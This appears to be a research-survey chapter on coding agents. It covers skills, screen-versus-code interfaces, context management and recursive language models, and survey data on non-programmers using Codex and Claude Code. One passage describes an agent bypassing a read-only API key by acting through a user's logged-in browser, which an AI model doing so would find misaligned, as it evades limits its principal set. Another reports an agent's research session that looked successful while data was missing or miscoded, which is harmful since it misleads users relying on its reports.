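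Han and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving agents programming skills. They took 98 public skills, generated ten tasks for each, and ran every task with and without the skill in four setups. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills significantly improved results, two significantly worsened them, and 92 had no significant effect. With 98 skills and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so the six found are weak evidence of real effects.

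Some individual cases are more convincing, because the agents' records show what happened. A skill for Viper, a library that handles a program's settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. Without the skill, agents never added the library that the task required in half of their attempts. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points, because agents followed its templates even when they conflicted with the task's instructions, and put files in the wrong places.

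The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest. In *SkillsBench*, the gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models have already learned a lot from their training data. The effect also depends on the agent. Cheng and colleagues ran those 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and harness, and on 36.78% of the tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

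Skills that an agent writes for itself have done worse when it has to use them immediately. Li and colleagues had agents write skills for a task and then solve it with only those skills. Their pass rates were 8 to 12 points below those of agents with no skills. Some agents never opened what they had written, some of the content was wrong but stated confidently, and the writing took effort away from the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that such skills usually didn't help in investment tasks, where the agent had 12 turns in total. It leaves open whether skills that agents test and correct over time would do better.

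There is some evidence that an agent's own skills improve its performance. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), they raised an agent's average score from 74.92% to 85.24%, above the 81.17% it reached with human-written skills. This comparison covers only the tasks for which the agent had created a skill, and those may be the tasks that suited it. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) avoids part of that problem by testing on new tasks. As a robot-control agent's library grew from 0 to 136 skills, all acquired on other tasks, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 82.2%.

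A model may also have to learn how to use a library. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), giving an untrained model a library through its prompt lowered its performance. After reinforcement learning with the library, the agent did better than one trained without it and generated 59% fewer tokens.

The village hall skill has a good chance of being useful because no model could know in advance that this system counts in pence, and because the agent tested the script on real bookings. A skill that gave general advice about APIs probably wouldn't add much.

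### Code or the screen?

Agents have quickly become better at operating software through the screen, as measured by OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in real desktop applications. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports that people complete 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, while the best agents completed about 12% at its launch in 2024 and about 60% by late 2025. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original benchmark.

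The new benchmark has 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim that draws on emails, bank records and receipts. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. By October, Wang and colleagues were reporting these results, on a version of the benchmark updated in August:

| Interface | Model | Average score, with partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task |
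|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop, based on screenshots | Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | $28.43 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | Claude Opus 5 | 72.06% | 35.19% | $22.67 |
| CUA Driver | GPT-6 Astra | 68.82% | 31.50% | $10.05 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | GPT-6 Astra | 72.37% | 32.40% | $10.03 |

CUA Driver is an open-source interface that also offers code, accessibility and screen control, so the GPT-6 Astra rows compare two ways of combining these methods. The Claude rows come closer to comparing screen control alone with a combination of methods, but the screenshot result comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, and other details of the setup may differ.

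Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld, removing one route at a time to measure what each contributed. It scored 65.59% with every route available, 62.79% without the accessibility interface, and 66.08% without the screen. The small gain without the screen is within the normal variation between runs, though the model needed 12% more steps. Among calls that used either the screen or the accessibility interface, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility interface for 80%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%.

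*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, limiting each agent to either the screen or a set of prepared commands. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%, although the command-line agent used a newer model. The prepared commands could meet only 37.6% of the tests' requirements. After the researchers added what was missing, the command-line agent passed 69.3%. That figure is an upper limit, because they used the tests to decide what to add.

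The experiment also didn't let agents write their own code to edit files, so its results apply more to ready-made commands than to code in general. In a sample of failed command-line attempts, 93.8% failed because a command was missing or faulty. Screen agents mostly failed by doing steps in the wrong order, leaving some out or not finding the right control. They were also slower: the best one averaged 456 seconds per task, compared with 188 for the best command-line agent.

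Agents perform about equally well through a screen and through a text API when both offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) compared the two using the same model on four kinds of task, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in videos. The results were within four points of each other, and the screen was ahead in two of the four. They built the software themselves, and cluttered office applications may be harder to operate. But they also cite other work in which the strongest agents now do at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

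Reading images remains a weak point for agents. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues with questions that people find easy, visual perception caused most of the errors. This matters when a task depends on one small number in a screenshot, which an API would return as text. On long tasks, though, *OSWorld 2.0* traces most failures to other causes. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They can make these mistakes however they operate the software.

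Developers are therefore combining the routes. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), one program can contain clicks, accessibility operations and API calls, along with loops and conditions. For example, an agent can use code to process 200 rows and then click a button that has no equivalent command.

### What code can't reach

Some software gives a program no direct way to read or control it. The file format may be secret, the provider may have no API, or the application may draw its own controls without describing them to the accessibility interface. The agent may then have only the screen to work with. Some facts aren't in any software. If the scouts paid their deposit in cash and nobody recorded it, the agent's list will be wrong whether it works through code or the screen.

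Even when an API exists, the agent may lack permission to use it. If the agent tries to cancel a booking with the read-only key, the server will refuse. The agent might still manage to cancel it using the website in the treasurer's logged-in browser, but that would evade a limit the treasurer set on purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same policy to structured calls and to screen control.

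Documentation also leaves out rules that regular users know. The booking system might email every hirer whenever someone edits a booking, and an agent correcting a spelling mistake in 63 bookings would find this out only after the emails had gone out. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When a person adds an object in an application's window, the application often supplies a default name, but an agent using commands has to guess the name and often gets it wrong.

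Software updates can help an agent that writes new code for every task. Wu and colleagues tested two models on old and new releases of six applications, and both did better with the newest release of each application than with the oldest. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 33% to 65% because newer releases had clearer descriptions and more operations that did a whole job at once. A saved tool, however, was written for the old release and may not benefit from these changes.

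Suppose the booking provider renames the field `next_page`. The hall's client stops with an error, and the agent can repair it using the new documentation. But if the agent had written `data.get("next_page")`, which returns nothing when a field is missing, the loop would end after the first page, and the treasurer would get a list based on 50 bookings instead of 63. The test on the saved replies would still pass, because those replies contain the old field name. Only the live test, which compares the count with the monthly summary, would fail.

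## How do files and scripts help an agent handle more than it can read at once?

An agent can keep a long text in files and use programs to pull out the parts it needs, so only those parts take up space in its context window. Coding agents have used this method to answer questions about collections thousands of times larger than their windows. It works best when a search or simple rule can find the relevant passages, and adds little when the answer depends on reading the whole text closely.

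### What goes wrong as the context fills

The harness resends the growing prompt with every request. If each step adds k tokens, then after n steps the model has processed about

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Models also get worse at using a text as it gets longer, even when it is well short of filling the context window. Researchers call this context rot. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) measured it with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens. The length GPT-5 could handle depended on the task. It could find a single planted phrase in a very long text, but it scored 44% when it had to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list and count the results, and 0.1% when it had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list.

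*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that successful repairs mostly stayed under 20,000–30,000 tokens and that longer histories had lower success rates. This is weaker evidence that length itself does harm, because hard bugs take more steps and would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect.

When an agent reads a file and then edits it, the outdated copy stays in its context, as *StateTape* (2026) describes. *CORVUS* (2026) keeps only the current version of each file in the prompt and refreshes it before every step. This made the histories smaller and left pass rates about the same.

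### Thirty years of minutes

Suppose the village hall's committee wants to know how many noise complaints it has discussed in 30 years. The minutes of 360 monthly meetings come to about 1.8 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once.

If each meeting has its own file, the agent can search the folder for "noise" and read only the matching lines. The search finds most of the complaints, along with a report that the new boiler makes less noise. It misses the entry saying that a band "kept half of Church Lane awake". The agent adds "loud", "music" and "awake" to the search, then writes a script that removes the boiler report, groups the remaining matches by meeting and prints a short table.

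It also saves a notes file listing the complaints it has found, the years it has checked and what it has left to do. When old search results fill the context window, the harness can summarise or delete them, and the agent can carry on from its notes. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests a thorough version of this note-taking on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. The agent keeps a full log of the game on disk and searches it with code. It scored within 2–4 points of the strongest earlier harness at less than a quarter of the token cost.

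Even a long list of search terms may miss complaints with unusual wording. The agent can instead send each meeting's minutes to a separate model call and ask how many noise complaints they contain. Each call starts with an empty context, reads about 5,000 tokens, and returns only a number to the agent.

### Codex on a folder of text

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested how well an ordinary coding agent handles text stored in files. They gave Codex, running GPT-5, a question and the location of the text, and let it decide how to search. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The search agent in the table is GPT-5 with a retrieval tool that finds passages similar in meaning to a query.

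| Benchmark | Tokens of text | GPT-5 reading directly | Search agent | Codex with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 750 million | 20.0 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| Oolong-Synthetic (classify and count) | 536,000 | 59.2 | 31.4 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real (questions on long transcripts) | 385,000 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| LongBench (mixed reading tasks) | 188,000 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
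| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 3 trillion, as reported | 27.0 | 49.0 | 56.0 |

(The figure for Wikipedia should probably be three billion, since the English edition has only a few billion words.) For the two largest collections, GPT-5 received only a random sample of 100,000 tokens when reading directly, so the search agent is the fairer comparison there.

Codex changed its methods to suit the task. For web research, it searched repeatedly, using names from one document to look for the next. For the counting tasks, it wrote scripts. In one task, it had to find which user had the most contradictory sentence pairs among 1,772 unlabeled pairs. Codex started with a script that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then added more patterns after checking the results. A rule like this misclassifies many pairs, but it can still pick the right user if its errors are spread evenly across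 users.

Giving Codex a retrieval tool as well didn't reliably help. On BrowseComp-Plus, its score fell from 88.5 to 84.0 with one tool and 78.5 with another. Codex ran fewer searches of its own when it had a retriever, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the retriever's imperfect rankings. Codex also did better on 100 of the questions when the text was in separate files in folders, scoring 89%, compared with 83% when everything was in one large file. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to models' experience with code repositories, although a single huge file is also awkward to read in parts.

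### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues keep even the user's prompt out of the context window. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a harness that can run an existing model. It starts a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a Python session that runs code piece by piece and keeps variables between pieces. The harness stores the long prompt in one of these variables. It gives the main model, called the root, only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest.

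The root writes code, the REPL runs it, and the harness adds the code and a shortened version of its output to the root's context. This repeats until the code sets a variable called `Final`, and the harness returns that variable's value as the answer. The code can also call a function that sends a prompt to another model and returns the reply.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives a concrete version. The text is in a variable called `context`, the function `llm_query_batched` sends many prompts at once, and the harness cuts off each output at 20,000 characters. For the minutes, the root could write:

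```python
import re

meetings = re.split(r"\n(?=MINUTES OF )", context)
question = "How many noise complaints do these minutes record? Reply with a number only.\n\n"
replies = llm_query_batched([question + m for m in meetings])
counts = [int(r) for r in replies]
print(len(meetings), sum(counts))
```

If this prints `360 47`, the root can see that the text was split correctly and that the models counted 47 complaints. The models have now read all of the minutes, with no more than one meeting in each call.

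In an RLM, a loop produces the 360 sub-agent requests needed here, whereas in many other harnesses the model would have to write out each one itself. If the committee also wants to know which complaints are about the same hirer, comparing every pair takes 1,081 more calls but only a few more lines of code.

The root's context still fills up, but slowly. If its window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c, it has room for about K/c turns. With 272,000 tokens and 5,000 per turn, that is about 54 turns, each of which can start any number of calls. Because the answer is stored in a variable, it can be longer than anything the model could write in a single response.

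A call can itself be an RLM with its own REPL, which adds a level of recursion. An earlier paper, *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a REPL that can start another one for part of a task.

### How much the recursion adds

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the RLM's calls. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. The scores are percentages.

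| Method | Code questions (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Web research (6–11 million) | OOLONG, classify and count (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising as the window fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
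| RLM, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tests, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the context window, and OpenCode did slightly better than the RLM with one level of calls. The calls mattered more on the OOLONG tests, which require interpreting what each entry means. Without calls, the model resorted to keyword rules. On OOLONG-Pairs, even the RLM without calls did far better than OpenCode, probably in part because the answer is a long list that code can build in a variable.

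Some of these differences are small. OOLONG has 50 tasks here, so the RLM's lead of 56% to 52% over OpenCode is only two tasks. The summarising agent was also at a disadvantage because a much weaker model wrote its summaries to save money.

With one level of calls, answering a web research question cost $0.99 on average, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75. Costs varied a lot, though, and a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer were expensive. Recursion can also multiply mistakes. Qwen3-Coder's programs contained more syntax errors, and its score on code questions fell from 66% without calls to 44% with three levels.

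Cao and colleagues also tested RLMs, and Codex beat them on all four benchmarks they tried, scoring 71.8 to the RLM's 64.4 on Oolong-Synthetic, for example. Each team's preferred method won its own comparison, but the teams used different coding agents and different parts of Oolong, so their results don't directly contradict each other. On most tests in both papers, keeping the text outside the context worked better than having GPT-5 read it directly.

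LongBench is an exception. Codex hardly used its tools there and scored about the same as GPT-5 reading directly, while the RLM scored 54.0, seven points lower. Splitting a text can destroy the evidence a question depends on. For example, if someone asks when a committee began to lose confidence in its treasurer, there may be no word to search for, and the minutes of any one meeting may not show it. A model would have to track the change in tone over several years of minutes.

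### Finding the right passages

Agents are far from precise even at searching code, which they know best. *ContextBench* (2026) compared the code that agents retrieved with the code that expert developers had marked as necessary for solving 1,136 programming tasks. In a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 with simple shell commands found 61% of the necessary lines on average, but only 30% of the lines it retrieved were necessary. No model's F1 score, which combines the two measures, reached 0.35 for lines.

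The second figure overstates the problem, because the developers worked backwards from a known repair and kept the marked code as short as possible, whereas someone looking for a bug has to read code that turns out to be irrelevant. A more serious problem is that agents often opened necessary code but didn't use it in their repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 did this most and solved the fewest tasks.

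More elaborate search systems mostly did no better than the shell commands at finding code, although one, Prometheus, solved 51.2% of the tasks compared with 47.2%. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may search more precisely.

### Why throwing everything away can work

DeepSeek tried cruder methods on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research questions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model scored 51.4 with no context management. Its window holds 128,000 tokens, and more than 20% of the questions needed more than that. DeepSeek then had the harness shorten the context whenever it was 80% full. Summarising the history raised the score to 60.2, with an average of 364 steps. Deleting all earlier tool calls and their results instead raised it to 67.6.

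DeepSeek's explanation is that deletion gives the model room for more steps, when the attempt would otherwise end at the context limit. BrowseComp also suits deletion, because the question stays in the context and the agent can search for the same web pages again. Deletion may also help the model abandon a wrong lead, which a summary can carry forward. DeepSeek didn't test that explanation, but an agent that no longer has its earlier searches is in effect making a new attempt, and deletion scored about as well as running several independent attempts and picking the one with the fewest steps.

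If the agent kept no notes, deletion would work badly for the noise complaints, because the agent would start counting again from the first meeting after every reset.

Commercial agents use gentler methods to shorten their history. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code first trims old tool results and replaces the history with a summary only when the window is nearly full. Codex keeps the user's most recent messages when it shortens the rest. The paper also cites a SWE-bench study by Lindenbauer and colleagues, in which the harness replaced old tool results with placeholders but kept the model's reasoning and tool calls. This method solved as many tasks as summarising, at half the cost.

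Summaries tend to lose details that don't seem important at the time. If the treasurer says at the start that nobody should email the scouts, a summary 100 steps later may describe the bookings perfectly but omit that instruction. Busch and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that summaries preserve such side constraints only about 17% of the time.

### Do instruction files help?

Putting standing instructions in a file that the harness loads every time can keep them from getting lost. Many software projects have such a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with a description of the repository and rules for working on it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files with four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files.

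Files the agents wrote lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. The agents' files increased costs by 20% or more, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the repository didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

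Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it would often miss even a 30-point difference. In most of the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake in the code. One file's warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes did seem to save time. With the warning in every prompt, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7.

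Both studies measured success by running tests, so their results may understate the value of files that state a project's conventions. Those conventions mattered to the maintainers in METR's study.

Even well-chosen information about earlier work can add little. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) gave agents short summaries of related tasks, selected using the known correct matches so that the agents couldn't retrieve the wrong ones. With these summaries, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 23.94% of the tasks, up from 22.60%.

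### Letting the model manage its own context

An agent that summarizes its history at a fixed threshold may have to do so in the middle of a difficult repair. In *SWE-MeM*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to shorten their history. The model calls a tool, selects which steps to replace, and writes a summary of them and a list of remaining work. It might condense 20 steps of failed tests into two sentences but keep an important function word for word.

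Gao and colleagues first trained the models on successful examples and then with reinforcement learning, using the project's tests as the verifier. They split each rollout wherever the model had shortened its context, so that training used the same text the model had seen when it acted.

Before training, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context window and 51.6% with a 256,000-token window. After training, it solved 60.2% with the smaller window. Most of the gain didn't depend on training, since the untrained model reached 58.4% when GPT-5.1 made the decisions about its context. However, GPT-5.1 is a stronger model, and its summaries may have contained useful thinking about the task.

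They also gave a smaller trained model a 256,000-token window and took the tool away. Its score fell from 43.4% to 37.6%, which suggests that shortening the history helps even when there is plenty of room. (The model had learned to rely on the tool, so this may exaggerate the benefit.)

*Librarian Agents* (2026) trains models to organise a folder of documents before anyone asks a question. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model working as an RLM, and the small model's scores rose by a median of 28% on four unrelated tests.

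The strongest current models may not need special training to manage their context. Busch and colleagues gave seven models a paragraph of advice and two tools for managing context, then ran them through long sessions of mixed programming tasks. The sessions included facts and rules that the models had to remember later. With Claude Opus 5.5, their harness matched Claude Code's success rate and cost 49% less than Claude Code with its default settings, or 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window.

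Some of the other models shortened their context so often that they lost much of the saving, because changing an early part of the history cancels the provider's discount on the repeated text after it. Claude Haiku and Muse Wonder never shortened their context, even though they had the same tools and advice.

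## Who uses coding agents for work other than programming?

In June 2026, most people who used OpenAI's Codex used it mainly to program, but roughly a third used it mostly for something else. This second group had grown from almost nothing in August 2025, much faster than the group that mainly programmed. All Codex users together were still a tiny fraction of the people who used ChatGPT. The detailed figures come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents and count their users in different ways. The figures show what people try to do with agents, but not whether training on code made the models better at those tasks.

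### Whose work counts as programming?

"Non-developer" work with a coding agent can mean work done by people who aren't programmers, or tasks other than programming. A lawyer who has an agent write a program to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts fits only the first meaning, while a programmer who uses one to turn a week of messages into a status report fits only the second. A lawyer who has an agent draft a memo about the contracts, and never sees any code, fits both.

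OpenAI's researchers classified Codex users by the tasks they requested. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label each request as typical of a developer, a general knowledge worker or someone with a personal errand. They then gave each user the most common label among that user's requests over the previous 30 days.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) groups Claude Code users by occupation, which a model inferred from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents in the project. The model was instructed not to treat coding as a sign that the user codes for a living.

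| What the person mostly does | OpenAI's label | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer has the agent write a program that finds missing clauses | Developer | Legal occupation |
| A lawyer has it draft memos | General knowledge worker | Legal occupation |
| A programmer has it draft status reports | General knowledge worker | Software occupation, if the files give it away |

OpenAI's count of non-developers therefore leaves out lawyers who make software and includes programmers who write reports. Johnston and colleagues checked their labels against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The labels classified more than 90% of the engineers as developers and more than 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. This suggests that the labels work for typical engineers and salespeople, but it is little evidence of how well they work for a marketing manager who spends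 the week building small apps.

### How much growth, and from what base?

Johnston and colleagues compared personal-plan users, business-plan users and OpenAI staff, using data up to June 11, 2026. Output tokens in the table are totals for Codex and ChatGPT combined. The growth figures are from OpenAI's summary of the study.

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
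| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Growth in non-developers since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The growth figures are so large because there were hardly any non-developers to begin with. By the study's finer categories, non-developers made up about 38% of individual Codex users in June 2026 and about 30% of organisational users. That is about 380 of every 1,000 individual users. Dividing 380 by the growth factor of 137 gives about three non-developers the previous August for every 1,000 individual users in June. The same calculation for organisations gives fewer than two.

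The growth curves may also exaggerate the rise, because the researchers labelled users by their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026, and applied those labels to earlier months. Someone who tried Codex on a spreadsheet in August 2025, disliked it and never came back would have no label, so the August count seems to leave them out. This would inflate growth among developers too, but the effect would be largest for whichever group gave up more often. The curves are also based on a 3% sample of users, which makes a very small starting number less certain.

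OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives a lower share of non-programmers, with knowledge workers making up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June. In the study, the matching category makes up about 30% of individual users and 26% of organisational users. The study counts everyone active within 28 days, so it includes more occasional users, which may explain part of the difference.

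Even the "under 1%" figure needs care, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code. In the week before June 11, the model used at least one tool in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. So some people who never opened Codex were getting a little agent work done in ChatGPT, and some Codex users were just chatting.

### Fifty lawyers

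For a subset of outside organisations, Johnston and colleagues could also sort users by job title. Among legal staff, Codex produced 1.9% of the average user's output tokens but 17.6% of the group's total. The first figure is the average of each person's Codex share, while the second is Codex's share of everyone's tokens combined.

Suppose a firm has 50 lawyers. Of these, 49 use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, and one uses only Codex and generates 105,000. Codex's average share per lawyer is 2%, but its share of the firm's 595,000 tokens is 17.6%. One lawyer who generates about ten times as many tokens as each of the others is enough to produce the gap between the two figures.

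The average better reflects how a typical lawyer works, while the total shows where the computing goes. Neither figure shows how many lawyers use Codex, since several occasional users could produce the same average as one person who uses nothing else. The pattern is the same for engineers, but the figures are higher, at 26.8% for the average engineer and 88.3% for the group.

Tokens are also an awkward measure of work. An agent drafting a memo may first output commands to find the files and a script to extract their text, while a chatbot may output only the memo. The 17.6% could therefore correspond to a considerably smaller share of the legal work these people do with AI.

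Inside OpenAI, the average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. In January 2026, the figure for both departments was close to zero. It reached about 20% by early April, then rose to about 75% within a month, while the company ran training sessions and regularly collected feedback. Staff have no usage limits, and they run agents in parallel far more than customers do. At some point in a week, 28.6% of staff had five or more agents working at once, while 67.4% of organisational users never ran more than one at a time.

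Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on things like training, management expectations and access to files, because otherwise people with the same models would use them similarly everywhere. The speed of the change in OpenAI's legal department supports this. But OpenAI has an interest in its staff using its product, and those staff know AI unusually well. Their habits show what a determined company can bring about. Other legal departments might try just as hard and decide the agent isn't worth using.

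### What people ask for

Johnston and colleagues also had a model sort requests by the outcome the user wanted. In all three populations, the most common categories involved software. Outside OpenAI, people in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex for what they call knowledge artifacts, such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI's staff had the widest range of uses, including research, planning and recruiting.

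The categories don't cleanly separate programming from other work. "Application management", which the researchers group with software work, includes typing records into a customer database and clicking through websites. "Knowledge artifacts" includes the README files and technical specifications that programmers write. An office assistant who has Codex update 200 customer records would therefore count toward the software total, and a programmer documenting a library toward the knowledge-work total.

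There is better evidence that people outside engineering use Codex to make software, at least within OpenAI. According to OpenAI, engineering or coding accounted for more than a quarter of its business staff's work with Codex. The company's examples of technical work by non-engineers include automation, debugging and converting data between formats.

Some of the evidence that people use coding agents for other work is anecdotal. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, a journalist whose knowledge of code stops at early-2000s HTML describes using Codex and Claude Code to fill out expense reports, sort email, make hair appointments and report packages stolen from the lobby. Packages are stolen often enough that automating the reports has saved time.

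Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* cites an OpenAI report in which data analysis was knowledge workers' fastest-growing task, up 110% week over week, followed by research at 37%. Such rates can't last long, since ten weeks of 110% growth would multiply the amount of data analysis by more than 1,600.

The requests also seem to be getting bigger. In December 2025, 35.4% of sampled users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026 that share was 70.2%, and the share with at least one eight-hour request had risen from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data, and a model estimated how long each request would have taken.

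People who use Codex more would cross these thresholds more often even if their typical request stayed the same. If 2% of requests are eight-hour jobs, a person who makes ten requests has an 18% chance of making at least one such request, and a person who makes 50 has a 64% chance. Johnston and colleagues tested the model's time estimates on 1,000 competitive programming problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That test doesn't measure how well the model estimates the time needed for a contract review.

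### Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out automated runs and sessions inside other companies' code editors. A model read each transcript and chose the activity that best described the session's purpose.

About 56% of sessions were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code or for orchestrating other agents. Another 17% were for installing, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software. Planning a change or working out how a system works accounted for 14%, and the remaining 13% produced data analysis or prose.

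The share of sessions spent on writing and analysis roughly doubled over the period, from about 10% to about 20%. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Because these are shares, people may have fixed as many bugs as before while doing more of other kinds of work. The figures also combine all occupations, so the growth in writing and analysis could come from accountants new to coding agents or from programmers who started using the agent for their reports.

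Anthropic's model inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media, then management, then science. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were management, sales and law.

Among sessions that added or changed at least one line of code, those by people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates for the ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group's, and the rate for managers was slightly higher than the software group's.

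The rates of verified success look low because the standard is strict. It requires the model to judge that the user got what they wanted, and the transcript to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to a project) or the user's explicit approval. At least partial success doesn't require such evidence and was much more common, at 89% for software occupations and 88% for the others.

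The five-point gap could overstate or understate the real difference. Programmers routinely run tests and make commits, whereas a lawyer may take the finished script and close the window, so the measure probably misses more of the lawyers' successes. But a lawyer who can't read code may approve a script that skips every tenth contract. Anthropic suggests that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say when they are satisfied. People in different occupations may also bring tasks of different difficulty, and the reported rates don't appear to adjust for that. The small gap between programmers and others is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer could take over a programmer's project.

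Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. The agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then paid a graduate student to check the work by hand. Axios reports that the agent had failed to collect some of the data and had coded some of it wrongly. To someone reading only the transcript, the session would have looked like a success.

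### Knowing the subject

Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone with doctoral-level expertise. Anthropic's data also suggest that expertise helps, but that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. A model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

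An experienced programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner on this scale. An accountant who can't program but tells the agent exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow counts as an expert. The village hall's treasurer would also count as an expert, because they know the deposit is £20 and would notice the mistake if a list showed the scouts owing £2,000.

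Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and at least partial success in 77%. Users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success in 28–33% of sessions and at least partial success in 91–92%. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt.

Expertise also helped in sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or an annoyed user. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of theirs, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic notes that experts who hit trouble are probably working on harder problems, which would make their true advantage larger.

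To rule out some other explanations, Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that matched in kind of work, subject, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group. A more basic problem is that the expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript. If a session goes badly, the user may ask vaguer questions and Claude may correct them more often, and both would lower the expertise rating. Some of the effect could therefore come from failure making users look less expert. Rating expertise before the session started would avoid this.

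Still, the result fits how people divide the work with agents. In Anthropic's sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the agent decides most of how the work is done, programming knowledge should matter less than knowing what a correct result looks like.

### Cowork and the second half of 2026

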